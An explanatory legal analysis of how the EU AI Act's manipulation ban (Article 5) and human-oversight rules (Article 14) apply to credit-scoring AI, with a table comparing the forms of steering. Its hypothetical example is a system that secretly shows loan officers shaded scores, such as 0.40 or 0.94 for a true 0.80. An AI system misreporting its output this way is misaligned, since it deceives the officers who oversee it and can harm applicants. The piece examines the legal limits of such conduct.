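Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. To be banned, a technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban applies only when all of these conditions are met, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

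The harm can fall on "another person", so the ban can apply when a bank deceives an officer and an applicant suffers. Under the European Commission's *Recital 29*, significant harm includes sufficiently important damage to financial interests. Secretly showing 0.40 for an applicant with a 0.80 chance to prevent a loan could therefore meet the conditions. Showing 0.94 to correct an officer's misreading probably would not, if it caused no significant harm. A published persuasion rule would be difficult to call deceptive, since the officer knows what the marks mean.

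The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026, while Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2025. A year after the ban took effect, Future of Privacy Forum reported that authorities had announced no enforcement action under it.

Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. A provider can normally avoid the high-risk category by showing that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. But this exemption never applies to systems that profile people, so a bank could not escape the rules by calling its credit score only a recommendation.

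According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Secret shading is hard to reconcile with these requirements, even when it is meant to help, because an officer who doesn't know that 0.94 stands for 0.80 can't interpret the output correctly. A bank that explained its persuasion rule could probably comply and still steer the officer.

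These requirements are not yet in force for credit scoring. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

On a plain reading, the three rules would reach different forms of steering:

| Form of steering | GDPR after the SCHUFA ruling | AI Act, Article 5 | AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) |
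|---|---|---|---|
| Secret shading that harms applicants | If lenders rely heavily on the score | Probably banned | Probably a breach |
| Secret shading that corrects a misreading | If lenders rely heavily on the score | Probably allowed | Probably a breach |
| Published persuasion rule | If lenders rely heavily on the score | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Honest scores that appear selectively, without notice | If lenders rely heavily on the scores | Depends on deception and harm | Possibly a breach |

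*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers, the companies that supply AI systems, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. A bank that builds its own decision aid is both the provider and the user. Under Article 14, its officers' ability to detect the steering would then depend on what the bank chose to tell them, unless a regulator checked.
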